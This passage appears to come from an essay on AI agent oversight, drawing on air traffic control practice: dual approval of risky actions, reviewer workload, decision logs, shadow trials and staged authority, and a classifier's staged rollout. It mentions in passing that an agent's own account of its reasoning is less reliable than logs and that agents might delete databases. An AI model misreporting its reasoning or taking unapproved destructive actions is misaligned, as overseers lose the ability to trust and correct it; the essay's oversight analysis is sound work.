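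Having someone other than the user approve an agent's actions loses the user's knowledge of what they asked for, which is hardest for a classifier to judge and which a stranger would have to ask about. It would be sensible for the user to decide whether an action matches the request, and for someone else to decide whether the company can accept the damage if it goes wrong. An agent would then need both approvals to delete a customer database.

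Having an independent person review every ordinary action would take too many reviewers. Suppose ten developers run five agents each, and each agent needs a decision every half hour, which makes 100 decisions an hour. If an independent reviewer needs three minutes for each, the ten developers would keep five reviewers busy. If only one action in 50 is serious enough to need a second person, one reviewer could serve all ten developers with most of the hour to spare. This reviewer would depend on a rule or a classifier to pick out the right actions.

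Gaube and colleagues want air traffic software to log the steps behind each prediction, such as the wind estimate and the aircraft's assumed performance, so that experts can trace why a prediction was wrong. This part of the framework takes little work and applies directly to agents, whose logs could record which files and permissions they relied on for each decision. These records are more reliable than an agent's own account of its reasoning.

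### Extending authority in stages

Remedies that worked in a trial may fail in use, so operators usually introduce automation gradually. In a shadow trial, the software receives live data and makes decisions that nobody acts on. It can then advise, act alone on simple cases, and finally take on harder ones. Maastricht is following roughly this order, with its decision aid LORD already in use and ARGOS still to come. Gaube and colleagues report that in most air traffic organisations, changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before being used with real traffic.

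The British project is still early on this path. Carvell and colleagues report examinations in a simulator. They next plan a more realistic simulator, an open training sector that other researchers can use, and talks with the regulator about a formal way to approve such software.

Shadow trials are safe but provide limited evidence. If the controller turns one aircraft and the software would have turned the other, the controller's choice changes the traffic and nobody sees how the software's choice would have worked out. Researchers have to replay the situation in a simulator, using assumptions about pilots and wind. A disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean there was a mistake, since controllers disagree with each other.

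Showing that a failure is rare takes a very long trial. To show with 95% confidence that software loses separation less than once in 10,000 hours, a centre needs about 30,000 hours without a loss of separation. One sector open day and night would take almost three and a half years to reach that total. Ten sectors could reach it in about four months, but those months might not include the winter storms or summer peaks that cause trouble.

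The middle stages can also be worse than the first or last, as in NASA's 2012 trial, when controllers handled more traffic with software that only advised them. An operator can avoid this by giving the software more authority first and adding traffic only after the new arrangement has proved safe.

Commercial pressure can shorten the stages, and the FAA expanded SMART before its validation period had ended. A validation period protects people only if someone has written down the criteria for failure beforehand. The same document should specify when the software loses authority, since otherwise the plan has no way to return to an earlier stage.

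Anthropic has also extended its classifier in stages, but by type of customer, giving the administrators of large organisations more time. In October 2026 it announced that the classifier would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. It said it had used its findings to strengthen the feature across its products, but it published test data only for the coding agent. An assistant that sends emails or fills in forms can do different kinds of harm, and an 89% catch rate on dangerous commands is weak evidence that the classifier would catch those.

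Stages ordered by risk would suit agents better. An agent could first propose changes that a developer compares with their own, then make changes in a sandbox, then work on live systems where every change can be undone, and only after that take irreversible actions. But AI developers release new versions of their models every few months, and one version's record is weak evidence about the next. An operator could keep the old version in charge while the new one runs in shadow mode on the same tasks, which takes extra computing but does not put anyone's data at risk.
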